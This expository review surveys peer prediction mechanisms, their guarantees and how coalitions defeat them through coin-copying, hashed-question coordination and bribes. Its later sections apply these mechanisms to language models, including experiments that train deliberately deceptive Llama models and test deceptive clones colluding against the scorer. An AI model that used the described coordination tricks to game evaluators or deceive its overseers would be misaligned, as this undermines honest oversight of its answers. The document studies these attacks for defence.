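Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoids the approximation by using a polynomial measure. The mechanism divides the questions into two batches, each with at least as many questions as there are answer options. For each batch, it makes a table that counts how often each pair of reports occurred. It then multiplies the determinants of the two tables. With more than two agents, each receives the sum of these products over all its peers.

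For two options, the determinant is the product of the two counts of agreement minus the product of the two counts of disagreement. If two agents both say "good" six times in a batch of ten, both say "bad" twice, and disagree once in each direction, the determinant is 6 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 11. Separate batches matter because squaring the determinant from a single batch would give even agents that report at random a positive average payment.

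In the smallest version, each batch has two questions. A batch's determinant is 1 if the agents agree on "good" for one question and "bad" for the other, −1 if they disagree on both, in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the determinant averages 0.065, the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, and the product of the two batches' determinants averages the square of that, 0.0042. Because the average is squared, the designer doesn't need to know whether the agents tend to agree or disagree.

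If either agent always says "good", the payment is 0. If both swap the labels, they earn 0.0042, the same as for honest reports. An agent that swaps its labels while its peer stays honest also earns 0.0042, because both determinants change sign, which leaves their product unchanged. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, that agent would have lost 0.065. A designer using determinants therefore needs another way to confirm that "good" means good, such as a few questions with known answers.

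Honesty is best because no reporting strategy can increase the absolute value of the determinant of the joint frequencies. A strategy can be written as a table of the probabilities of each report after each signal, and using it multiplies that determinant by the determinant of the table. The table's determinant always lies between −1 and 1, and reaches those limits only if the agent is honest or relabels its answers. Changing half of the "bad" reports to "good" gives a table with a determinant of 0.5, which cuts the average payment to a quarter.

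Kong also shows that the payments can rank agents by accuracy without ground truth, provided their errors are independent given the truth and at least three agents are informative. In the running example, an agent that is right 90% of the time would earn 78% more on average than one that is right 80% of the time, if each is paired with the same 80%-accurate peer.

### What "dominantly truthful" means

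Kong calls a mechanism dominantly truthful if it meets two conditions. Honesty must give each agent its highest expected payment whatever strategies the others use. And if the agent believes that at least one informative peer is honest, honesty must pay strictly more than any strategy except relabelling. A peer is informative if the matrix of the two agents' joint signal frequencies has a nonzero determinant. Without the second condition, a mechanism that paid every agent a flat fee would qualify. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) uses a looser version of the second condition, in which honesty has to beat only uninformative reports.

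This is a stronger guarantee than an honest equilibrium, but "whatever strategies the others use" covers only a limited set of strategies. Kong assumes that each question's signals are drawn independently from the same distribution, which the agents need not know or agree about. Kong also assumes that the agents report without communicating, and the proof fails if their reports depend on an outside signal they share, such as the answers of a language model they all consult. Examining a question must also take no effort, since no mechanism of this kind can motivate an agent to make an effort when its peers don't.

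Another assumption is that each agent uses the same strategy on every question. Shnayder and colleagues prove that their own mechanism doesn't need this assumption if each agent receives the questions in a separate random order. An agent that changes strategy from question to question then earns the same on average as one that chooses among those strategies at random for each question. Their proof relies on payments being linear in the frequencies of report pairs, and a product of determinants is not.

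Real reviewers may well break the assumption that they apply one rule to every question. For example, a student who sees a whole stack of essays before grading may be reluctant to fail all of them. Frongillo (2026) proves in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* that if an agent's peers each apply one rule to every question, honesty is still a best reply for that agent, even compared with strategies that consider the whole batch at once.

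The guarantee fails when the peers use such strategies too. In Frongillo's example, two agents answer four questions. On each question both see the same signal, and they see "high" and "low" equally often. They earn 0.25 on average by reporting honestly, but 1 every time if both ignore their signals and report "high, low, high, low". The same pattern would also pay 1 in the running example, about 240 times as much as honesty. Giving each agent the questions in its own random order reduces the pattern's average payment to zero, unless the agents can base the pattern on something in the questions.

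### Sampling noise and other limits

Four questions are enough for honesty to pay best on average, but far too few for the payment to be reliable. In the running example, Kong's four-question payment is 0 for about 97% of honest batches. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, derive the least noisy payment with the same average for any fixed number of questions, when there are two options. For four questions, and scaled so that the highest possible average is 1, it works as follows:

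| Pattern of the four pairs of reports | Payment |
|---|---|
| Two agreements on "good" and two on "bad" | 8/3 |
| Two disagreements in each direction | 8/3 |
| One of each of the four possible pairs | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

This cuts the variance by almost half in the running example, but honest agents still lose money in 3.6% of batches and gain it in only 2.4%. The standard deviation is about 29 times the average payment of 0.017, and still about 1.4 times the average with 100 questions. Kong proves that with enough questions, the more accurate of two agents will score higher with any desired probability, but more questions are needed when their accuracies are closer.

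More options make the noise worse. With the essay grades above and the minimum of six questions, the determinant payment is always −1, 0 or 1 and averages only 0.00014 for honest agents. Correlated agreement's individual payments are also −1, 0 or 1, but they average 0.28.

No other formula can keep the full guarantee with fewer questions. Aznag and colleagues prove that with three questions or fewer, any payment that averages zero for independent reports and never rewards distortion, whatever the distribution of signals, must average zero for everyone. Dasgupta and Ghosh need only three questions because they assume that the agents' signals are positively correlated. With four or five questions and two options, the determinant measure is the only one that works, apart from rescaled versions of it.

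*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to more options, proving that the minimum is always twice as many questions as options. If one agent rates films from one to five stars and the other only says whether it liked them, no fixed number of questions suffices, because the agent with five options must earn zero on average. With three or more options, the determinant can also be zero for agents whose signals are related. This happens, for example, when the probabilities of the peer's signals given one signal are the average of those given two others.

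A designer can ask fewer questions on average by letting the number of questions vary. Aznag and colleagues give one rule that needs three on average, but the designer must sometimes keep asking until an agent repeats its first answer, and the payment grows the longer this takes. An agent can therefore raise its payment by withholding that answer for as long as it is willing to continue.

Alternatively, the designer can protect against fewer kinds of misreporting. Kong describes a payment that is computed over four questions and works for any number of answer options. It discourages relabelling and reports that ignore the signal, but not merging. In one of Kong's examples, an agent raises its average payment from 1/12 to 1/9 by reporting two of its three signals as one.

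These trade-offs may explain why correlated agreement remains attractive in practice despite its weaker guarantee. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method for scoring human data labellers on correlated agreement because that mechanism is simple and has performed robustly in tests, whereas the alternatives are often complex or produce highly variable scores.

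## How coalitions defeat peer prediction, and the defences

Most guarantees for peer prediction assume that each agent chooses its strategy alone. Jurca and Faltings work out what a designer who knows the prior can still promise when agents plan their reports together on questions with two possible answers. The result depends on whether every agent may join the coalition or some always report honestly. It also depends on whether the members must all follow one strategy, as when they take instructions from a public blog post, or can each be given a different one. Finally, it depends on whether members who gain can compensate those who lose. A party that runs several identities can always offset one identity's loss with another's gain, since it cares only about their total pay.

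### What a designer can guarantee

| | One shared strategy, no side payments | Different strategies, no side payments | Side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents may collude | Honesty can be the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy | Honesty can be an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone, but never the only one | None |
| Some agents are always honest | Honesty was the colluders' only equilibrium in every simulated case | Honesty can be the colluders' only equilibrium | Honesty can maximise the coalition's total pay |

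These results don't cover randomised strategies. They also require at least four agents when everyone may collude, because the mechanism has to compare each report with at least three others. It can then pay the most when all but one of the others agree with the report, and very little when they all agree.

In the running example with four agents, a designer could give an agent a reward of 1 for saying "good" when exactly two of the other three do, and 2.5 for saying "bad" when exactly two of the other three do. If all four agree, each gets 0.01. In all other cases an agent gets nothing. When all four are honest, they average about 0.40 each, and none can expect to gain by lying alone. If all four always say "good", they get 0.01 each.

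Side payments defeat this scheme. Suppose three agents always say "bad" and the fourth always says "good". The three earn 2.5 each and the fourth earns nothing, for an average of 1.875. The fourth agent would switch to "bad" to earn 0.01, and the arrangement would collapse, unless the others compensated it for staying. Agents that meet repeatedly may not need to transfer money, since they can take turns saying "good".

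No designer can make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning strictly the best choice whatever the others do, if everyone may collude. Suppose an agent knows exactly what the others will say. Its payment then depends only on its own report, so the same report pays best whether it saw "good" or "bad". For the same reason, no payment rule works if all the agents can compare signals before they report. (Kong's "dominantly truthful" mechanism is consistent with this, because honesty there only has to tie with other strategies when no peer is honest.)

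If some agents are always honest, the designer can make honesty each colluder's best strategy whatever the other colluders report, but only if the coalition includes no more than half of the agents. Beyond that, a colluder's partners submit at least as many reports as the honest agents and can offset the honest reports. Jurca and Faltings tested this limit on 5,000 random problems with 5 to 25 agents, and in more than 95% of them found payments that could withstand the largest coalition the limit allows. This protection cost almost nothing extra when fewer than a third of the agents colluded, but the cost rose exponentially above that.

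They also prove that a designer can make honesty the most profitable strategy for a party that controls all but one of the reports, if the remaining report is honest, though the payments may be impractically large. All these designs require the designer to know how many agents collude, and a rule built for a coalition of one size may not stop a smaller one.

### Copying a coin toss

Agents that always give the same answer earn nothing when payments are computed over many questions, so the simplest form of collusion fails. But a coalition can vary its answers without looking at the questions. Suppose a fair coin is tossed publicly for each question, and two agents both say "good" on heads and "bad" on tails. Their answers always match on the same question and match half the time across different questions, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly eight times as much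 as they would by being honest.

| | Both honest | Both copy the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | 0.0135 | 0.693 |
| Determinant of the joint distribution | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| Kong's four-question payment | 0.0042 | 0.25 |

Copying the coin is also an equilibrium. An agent that examines the answers while its peer copies the coin earns 0, because the coin is unrelated to the answers' quality.

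The attack breaks the assumption that agents' reports are related only through the signals the designer wants. The data processing inequality no longer protects these mechanisms, because an agent that sees the coin knows its peer's report exactly. The mechanisms measure how much information two agents share, and the coin gives them the maximum possible with two answer options.

Agents could follow the coin on only a few questions to avoid suspicion. If they follow it on one question in ten and answer the rest honestly, they agree on 71% of questions instead of 68%, which a designer might not notice. Their average payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule still rises by more than 80%, from 0.065 to 0.119.

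Agents can also coordinate without tossing a coin. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that they can hash an item's description, running its text through a function whose output looks random. They could then say "good" whenever the result is an even number. Once they have agreed on the function, they never need to communicate again. Giving each agent the questions in a different order does not prevent this, because the hash depends on the question, not its position.

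### Cheap signals and spot checks

The coin is an extreme case of a signal that all agents can easily observe and agree on but that carries little information about the truth. Gao and colleagues' main example is students grading each other's essays. Students can see an essay's length, formatting and number of grammatical errors at a glance. Those who grade on these features will agree with each other, perhaps more often than students who read carefully.

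Gao and colleagues prove that for any mechanism that relies only on the agents' reports and must work without knowledge of how their signals are distributed, there is some situation in which all the agents prefer a low-effort signal. Such a mechanism cannot distinguish the low-effort signal from the one that requires careful reading. If it pays more for one pattern of signals than for another, the low-effort signal may have the better-paid pattern. If both signals have the same pattern, the payments are equal and the low-effort signal saves the effort of reading. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often real low-effort signals earn more than careful work.

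A designer can also have a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, check some of the answers. Gao and colleagues compare two schemes that do this. Both reward agents for agreeing with the evaluator on checked items. On unchecked items, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays a flat fee.

Suppose examining an answer costs an agent 0.01 in the running example. The designer checks some answers and scores them with Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, using the correct answer in place of the peer's report. An honest agent then averages 0.108 per checked answer, and an agent that copies the coin averages 0. If unchecked answers earn a flat fee, honesty is worthwhile for each agent once the designer checks 9.3% of answers, whatever the other agents do. If unchecked answers instead earn Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment based on a peer's report, agents that copy the coin collect 0.5 on each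 of them. The designer would then have to check at least 82% of answers before honesty paid the group more than copying the coin.

Larger rewards for checked answers would lower both percentages. But Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction needs at least as many checks as the flat fee when agents have a low-effort signal like the coin. This holds for all the mechanisms they knew of that don't require knowledge of the signals, including correlated agreement and the robust truth serum. The flat-fee scheme had also worked well in a large class they studied over three years.

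The comparison uses a somewhat strict standard for peer prediction, because honesty must be the highest-scoring equilibrium. Honesty can be an equilibrium without any checks, so the checks would be unnecessary if agents could be relied on to choose it.

### An experiment with human players

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people choose the honest equilibrium. The researchers recruited 1,988 online workers to play 861 games. In each round, every player secretly received a sweet from one of two equally likely houses. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave gummy bears. Players then told a clown which sweet they had received, who paid them according to their claims. They could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims in earlier rounds. A game lasted 20 or 30 rounds, and each player received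 a bonus equal to their average payment.

The researchers tried four peer prediction rules. Two compared each player's claim with one other player's, and two used Jurca and Faltings's approach of comparing it with three other players' claims.

| Rule | Average pay for honesty | Pay for unanimity | Games that settled on honesty | Games that settled on unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 5% at most | About 46% on M&M's |
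| Three players, equal pay | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | Under 4% | 36% on gummy bears |
| Four players, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | None | None |
| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | None | Under 2% |

Under the equal-pay rule, players favoured gummy bears, apparently because those were slightly more common (55% of sweets). In exit surveys, players said they had deliberately coordinated on them. Under the four-player rules, unanimity was not an equilibrium and did not occur, but more than half of the players used a strategy close to random guessing instead of reporting honestly.

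In a fifth version, players received a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. Under three of the peer prediction rules, only 15% to 20% of players were. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic behaviour.

Kong and colleagues object that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort and that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have reason to tell them. The flat-fee players also played alone, so they had no one to imitate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can find a profitable uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other. It is weaker evidence about work such as careful grading, where a flat fee with no checks would reward people for doing nothing.

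Other experiments have given peer prediction more support. In one survey of psychologists, those scored with the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more questionable research practices than a control group. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and judged the evidence that they make people more truthful to be limited and generally weak.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues respond to the theoretical problem by changing the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium, including those in which agents randomise. They start with Miller and colleagues' method and choose a scoring rule that achieves this among the equilibria that use the signals. They then fine an agent whenever all the *other* agents give the same answer. The agent cannot influence this fine, so its incentives stay the same, but agents in a unanimous group always pay it.

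Under the logarithmic payments from the running example, without the fine, always saying "good" earns an average of −0.24 and honesty earns −0.56. If there are 11 agents and all are honest, the ten others all agree about 11% of the time, so a fine of 0.5 lowers the average for honesty to −0.61. If all of them always say "good", the ten others always agree, and the fine lowers the average to −0.74.

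With too few agents, honest groups would be unanimous so often that the fine could cancel its own benefit. Kong and colleagues calculate that at most 30 agents are needed when each sees "good" with a probability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 90%. The designer must also know the prior, and there must be only two possible answers, one more common than the other.

The guarantee covers only equilibria, but a coalition that can bind its members can also use strategies that are not equilibria. Suppose that nine of the 11 agents always say "good" and two always say "bad". No agent sees ten identical reports from the others, so nobody is fined. The nine average −0.50 and the two average −0.53, so they all do better than honest agents. This is not an equilibrium, because either of the two could score higher by switching to "good", but a party that ran all 11 agents could prevent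 the switch.

### Correcting for copied model answers

A designer who knows which low-effort signal agents are likely to use can correct for it. For people paid to label data, an obvious one is a language model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on one platform used language models for a text-summarising task. Two workers who copy the same model will often agree, so ordinary peer prediction may reward them.

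In this method, the requester also asks a language model the questions, groups them by the model's answer, and applies correlated agreement within each group. A worker is rewarded for matching a peer's answer to the same question and penalised for matching a peer's answer to a different question in the same group. Workers who copy the model give much the same answer throughout a group, so their rewards and penalties roughly cancel. If a designer could see the coin in the earlier attack, the same correction would cut the colluders' payment from 0.5 to 0 and leave honest agents with 0.065.

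The method can defend against every kind of cheating only if the requester's sample accounts for essentially all the correlation between a copied answer and the truth, and between any two copied answers. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition generally failed, because two separate answers from the same model remained correlated even after they controlled for a third.

A weaker condition is enough against workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest. After the scorer accounts for the model's answers, honest workers' answers must correlate more strongly with each other than a copier's do with an honest worker's or another copier's. This condition held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. The method may still fail against someone who combines their own judgement with the model's answer, for example by marking a comment as toxic if either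 one is "toxic".

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,459 social media comments, which workers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied a language model, guessed at random or mostly gave the most common label. They then measured how often a genuine worker outscored a cheat, where 50% is no better than chance.

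| Task, with copiers using GPT-4 | Correlated agreement | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 89% | 91% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 70% | 85% |

The gain was small for the comments and large for the comparisons. It was larger still when the mix of cheats was unfavourable. In the worst tenth of trials on the comparisons, correlated agreement scored 43% or less, so it ranked cheats above genuine workers more often than not. The corrected version scored 77% or less in its worst tenth. Older statistical methods did well when copiers were rare or used different models, since the copiers were then easier to distinguish from the other workers.

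The method usually beat plain correlated agreement even when the requester had the model's answers to only half the questions. If the requester doesn't know which model the cheats use, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker against several candidate models and keeping the lowest score.

The five models tested are now old, and the approach assumes that human judgement is the standard. If a model is much better than the workers, any agreement among them that its answers don't explain may just be shared mistakes. The correction also works only for low-effort signals that the designer can reproduce, so it fails if agents hash each question with a shared secret key to get a common random signal.

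### Bribing voters who are paid to agree

Some open networks pay participants for agreeing with the outcome of a vote. SchellingCoin, a proposal for establishing facts on a blockchain, would pay each voter who sided with the majority. Voters are meant to vote for the truth because they expect others to. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that can overturn such a vote at no cost to the briber.

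Suppose a statement is false and each voter in the majority earns $10. An attacker promises to pay $11 to everyone who votes "true", but only if "true" loses.

| | Most others vote "false" | Most others vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "false" | $10 | $0 |
| Vote "true" without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote "true" with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

The bribe makes voting "true" pay more whatever the others do. If everyone therefore votes "true", that answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. The voters don't have to trust each other or even believe that the attack will succeed, because the attacker compensates them if it fails.

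The voters must believe that the attacker would pay. With 1,001 voters, the most the attacker could owe is $5,500, for 500 votes on the losing side. An automatic contract on a blockchain can hold the money and make the promise credible. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues (2025) study blockchain incentives when such contracts are cheap and require no trust, and note that cryptography can often verify that a bribed participant did what the briber wanted. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, analyse bribes for following instructions and bribes that depend on the attack's success. Miller's version instead pays only if the attack fails.

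Buterin considers several defences. A later vote could decide who deserves payment for the current one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all future votes as well. But if voters expect the attacker to win one distant vote, that expectation undermines every vote before it. Voters could instead split almost evenly, so that the truth narrowly wins and a large minority collects the bribe. This fails because each voter would do better by always taking the attacker's side.

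Buterin prefers large deposits, which voters on the losing side forfeit when the result is close. If each voter in the example deposited $1,000, the attacker would need to offer more than $1,010 per vote and show that it could pay about $505,000. The attack would still cost nothing if it succeeded, but fewer attackers could make a credible offer. Buterin also notes that Bitcoin-style mining has the same theoretical weakness but has survived in practice, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic.

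### Copying scores in Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI work. "Miners" run AI models and "validators" score their output. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), 41% of newly issued tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the creator of the market they work in. The network compares each validator's scores with a median weighted by stake (the tokens behind each validator). It cuts scores above this median and reduces the rewards of validators who depart from the consensus.

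Suppose that validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The weighted median is 0.3, so the network cuts the 0.9 to 0.3. This stops a minority from inflating a friend's score, but it also cuts a high score from a validator that alone has noticed excellent work.

The rule also gives validators a reason to copy. A validator that can see the others' scores before submitting its own could report the median, earn the rewards for agreement and avoid the expense of testing any miners. If many did so, the consensus would depend on the few that still ran tests. The network could require validators to submit encrypted scores and reveal them later. That would prevent direct copying, but when miners' quality changes slowly, the previous round's scores would still predict the next consensus well.

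*Bittensor Protocol* describes the design as resistant to collusion by validators with up to 50% of the stake. That protection covers a minority that has already agreed to cheat, but a bribe like Miller's targets the honest majority, and the briber need not hold any stake.

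## Peer prediction applied to language models

The mechanisms described so far ask for a forecast or an answer from a short list. Language models mostly write prose, and two honest explanations of the same thing may not share a sentence, so a mechanism can't simply count matches. But a language model can also assign a probability to any text, so a designer can use one to supply the forecasts that Miller and colleagues calculated from a known prior.

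*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies peer prediction to written reviews. It scores a review by how well it helps a language model predict another review of the same item. Reviews may predict each other for superficial reasons, such as a shared style, so the researchers first had a model rewrite them in a standard style. In a second version, they scored only what a review added to a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract. When they replaced human reviews of machine-learning papers with reviews by GPT-4, the average score fell, and it fell further with the weaker GPT-3.5. The synopsis version penalised both models more heavily.

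### Scoring one model's answer by another's

Qiu and colleagues apply the same principle to models that answer questions. Participants take turns as the source, whose answer earns the score, and the target, whose answer a separate language model called the "expert" has to predict. The expert can be much smaller than the participants because it never has to answer the question itself.

source's score = log(probability of target's answer, given source's answer) − log(probability of target's answer alone)

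The source's total score is the sum over all targets and experts. In practice, the expert receives a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers record the probability the expert gives to Bob's actual answer, then repeat this without Alice's answers. Answers often run to hundreds of words and include the reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the conclusion does.

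In the running example, an expert with the correct probabilities would give each agent +0.06 if both say "good", +0.39 if both say "bad" and −0.18 if they disagree. Agreement on "bad" scores higher because it is less likely to happen by chance. Honest agents average 0.0135, which is the mutual information between their reports.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share one prior about how the participants' private answers are related. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. Honesty is an equilibrium because a participant that misreports while the others are honest gives the expert misleading evidence, which can only worsen the expert's forecasts on average. The claim about other equilibria follows from the data processing inequality.

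Like the earlier guarantees based on that inequality, the theorem doesn't cover agents that copy a public coin toss. The comparison with other equilibria also assumes that the expert adapts to the participants' strategies. If both agents swap "good" and "bad", an expert that has adapted gives them 0.0135 on average, the same as honest agents get. An expert that treats the reports as honest gives them 0.174, about 13 times as much, because they mostly agree on "bad", which it predicts will be rare.

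Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since developers may train models on different data. Their second theorem instead draws every agent's prior independently from the same population of priors. It also slightly changes the method, by averaging the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. The numbers of participants and of experts must each be at least:

16 × (I + L)/ε × log[(I + L)/ε + K/δ]

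K is the number of possible answers. L limits how much two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ, and I limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's, both on a logarithmic scale. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than ε on average by being dishonest.

The theorem requires large pools. Suppose I and L are both 1, so that neither kind of difference exceeds a factor of 2.7. With four possible answers, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, it requires almost 1,500 participants and as many experts. If answers can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires around 1.6 million of each. The theorem gives a reason to expect large and varied pools to help, but it doesn't cover an experiment with four participants and one expert.

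### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. In the main training experiment, they made an 8-billion-parameter (8B) Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse this by training the model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. These answers came from four clones of the 8B model, one of which was instructed to deceive, and the only expert was a 0.135B model.

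Peer prediction training restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on grades from a language model judge, even when the judge had 7B parameters. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model, so it seems to have restored honesty without adding knowledge.

Since three of the four clones were honest, the scores might have favoured typical answers. To test this, Qiu and colleagues scored a group of three honest and three deceptive models from different families. The scores still helped to identify the honest models, though this experiment tested evaluation and not training. They found similar results with a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

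*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score differently. Three models with 1B to 2B parameters answer a mathematics problem in turn, and the last answer, written after seeing the others, serves as the reference. Each earlier model then trains on its own answer, and the update is smaller if that answer helped it predict the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks. But these updates make a model's own answer more likely, so the least predictive answers are reinforced most. A peer prediction reward does the opposite, so the gains are little evidence that such rewards work.

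### Why smaller experts did better

A judge needs to recognise a good answer, and Qiu and colleagues found that judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers also tested how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct, using participants with 0.5B to 8B parameters.

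| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because correctness is a yes-or-no measure. But with a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer prediction scores.

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on it, which increases both the benefit of honest testimony and the harm from false testimony.

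This explanation doesn't fit all the results. When the participants were an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7B Qwen model, a 0.36B expert scored the honest copy higher on 79% of questions, and a 3B expert did so on only 44%. But a 7B expert did so on 74%, and it did equally well when the participants had only 0.5B parameters, even though it should have had little need for their answers.

The theory also doesn't explain how the score can give two participants, A and B, different scores. If an expert's probabilities are consistent, A's answer helps the expert predict B's exactly as much as B's helps it predict A's. Both scores equal log[P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))], so an honest model and a deceptive one would always tie. Any difference must come from inconsistencies in the expert's forecasts, and another expert may not have the same ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing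 several on a small set of questions with known answers, but this requires some ground truth.

The results also varied by subject. Across combinations of models and domains, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 0.33 in other subjects. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so less accurate models tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects, but they didn't test this.

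### When several participants deceive

In their collusion test, Qiu and colleagues instructed one, two or three of four 8B clones to deceive. They compared the scores of honest and deceptive participants, which shows whether a ranking would put the honest ones on top. For the smaller expert, they also tested the incentive that matters for an equilibrium, which is whether a single participant would score higher by switching from deception to honesty while the other answers stayed the same.

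| Deceivers out of four | Higher scores, 7B expert | Higher scores, 0.36B expert | Does switching to honesty pay, 0.36B expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | Honest | Yes |
| 2 | Deceptive | Honest | Yes |
| 3 | Deceptive | Mixed | Yes |

The entries for switching describe the overall tendency. For three deceivers and the smaller expert, Qiu and colleagues report in their discussion that the expert could still detect deception, but they write in their graph's caption that the results for different subjects or settings conflict.

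The two comparisons can conflict because a participant's score depends on both its own honesty and its peers. An honest participant surrounded by deceivers may score lower than they do, even though it would gain nothing by deceiving too. The ranking of participants against each other matters more for the training method described above, because the researchers built each pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers of different participants. If most participants deceived and the expert favoured them, the training would teach the model to deceive.

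The running example shows how a majority can reverse the ranking. Suppose deceivers swap "good" and "bad", while the expert takes every report at face value. Each agent's score is its total over three peers.

| Deceivers out of four | Honest agent | Deceiver | Deceiver after switching to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −0.16 | 0.29 | −0.09 |

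Deception also beats honesty here by the switching measure once two agents deceive. The small expert's results were better, perhaps because the deceptive clones invented different falsehoods, which matched less closely than swapped labels. The clones had the same instructions but no agreed plan, so the test provides little evidence about agents that coordinate deliberately, for example by hashing the question.

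Qiu and colleagues concede that their theorems cover only one agent deceiving at a time, and that their method may fail when deceivers form a majority. They propose looking for guarantees like those in distributed computing, where a system can tolerate a limited share of faulty or malicious components.

### Inflating the score

Robertson and Koyejo (*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, 2025) came closer to testing a shared code. They scored answers on ten translation, summarising and reviewing tasks, then added artificial patterns to summaries of Reddit posts. The patterns raised a log-probability score like Qiu and colleagues' by 0.21 on average, and Lu and colleagues' score by 0.32. The largest rise was 0.97, in Lu and colleagues' score, when the researchers inserted short codes made by hashing the context.

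Robertson and Koyejo prefer to ask a language model whether two answers concern the same source. Their score is the share of matching pairs the model identifies correctly, plus the share of mismatched pairs it identifies correctly, minus 1. The score can't exceed 1, which limits how much a shared pattern can add. In the tests, the patterns added 0.07 on average. The theoretical guarantee still doesn't cover agents that share a source of randomness. Robertson and Koyejo also didn't test agents that pack their answers with details from the source to maximise overlap.

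Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, ran a broader test on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They manipulated texts without adding relevant information, for example by rephrasing them, appending empty filler or exaggerating their claims, and degraded others in ways such as deleting every other sentence. To compute their new score, they split a reference text into separate claims and use a model to check whether the candidate text supports each one. They then subtract the candidate's support for claims taken from an unrelated text, much as Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract chance agreement.

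| Scoring method | Manipulations that raised the score, out of 30 | Degradations that failed to lower it, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability score | 7 | 5 |
| Model as judge (range for four models) | 18–26 | 4–10 |
| Claim-by-claim score | 0 | 3 |

Five of the log-probability score's seven failures came from a single set of conference reviews. The best judge agreed with human ratings more closely than any other method on all four datasets that included them, so the method closest to human opinion may be easy to exploit.

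Xu and colleagues show that if the average score is always within some error of the true mutual information, no manipulation can raise that average by more than twice the error. But the error bound must also hold for manipulated texts, including ones unlike any the scoring model was trained on. The manipulations they tested were fixed in advance, and they note that training a model against the score might produce others.

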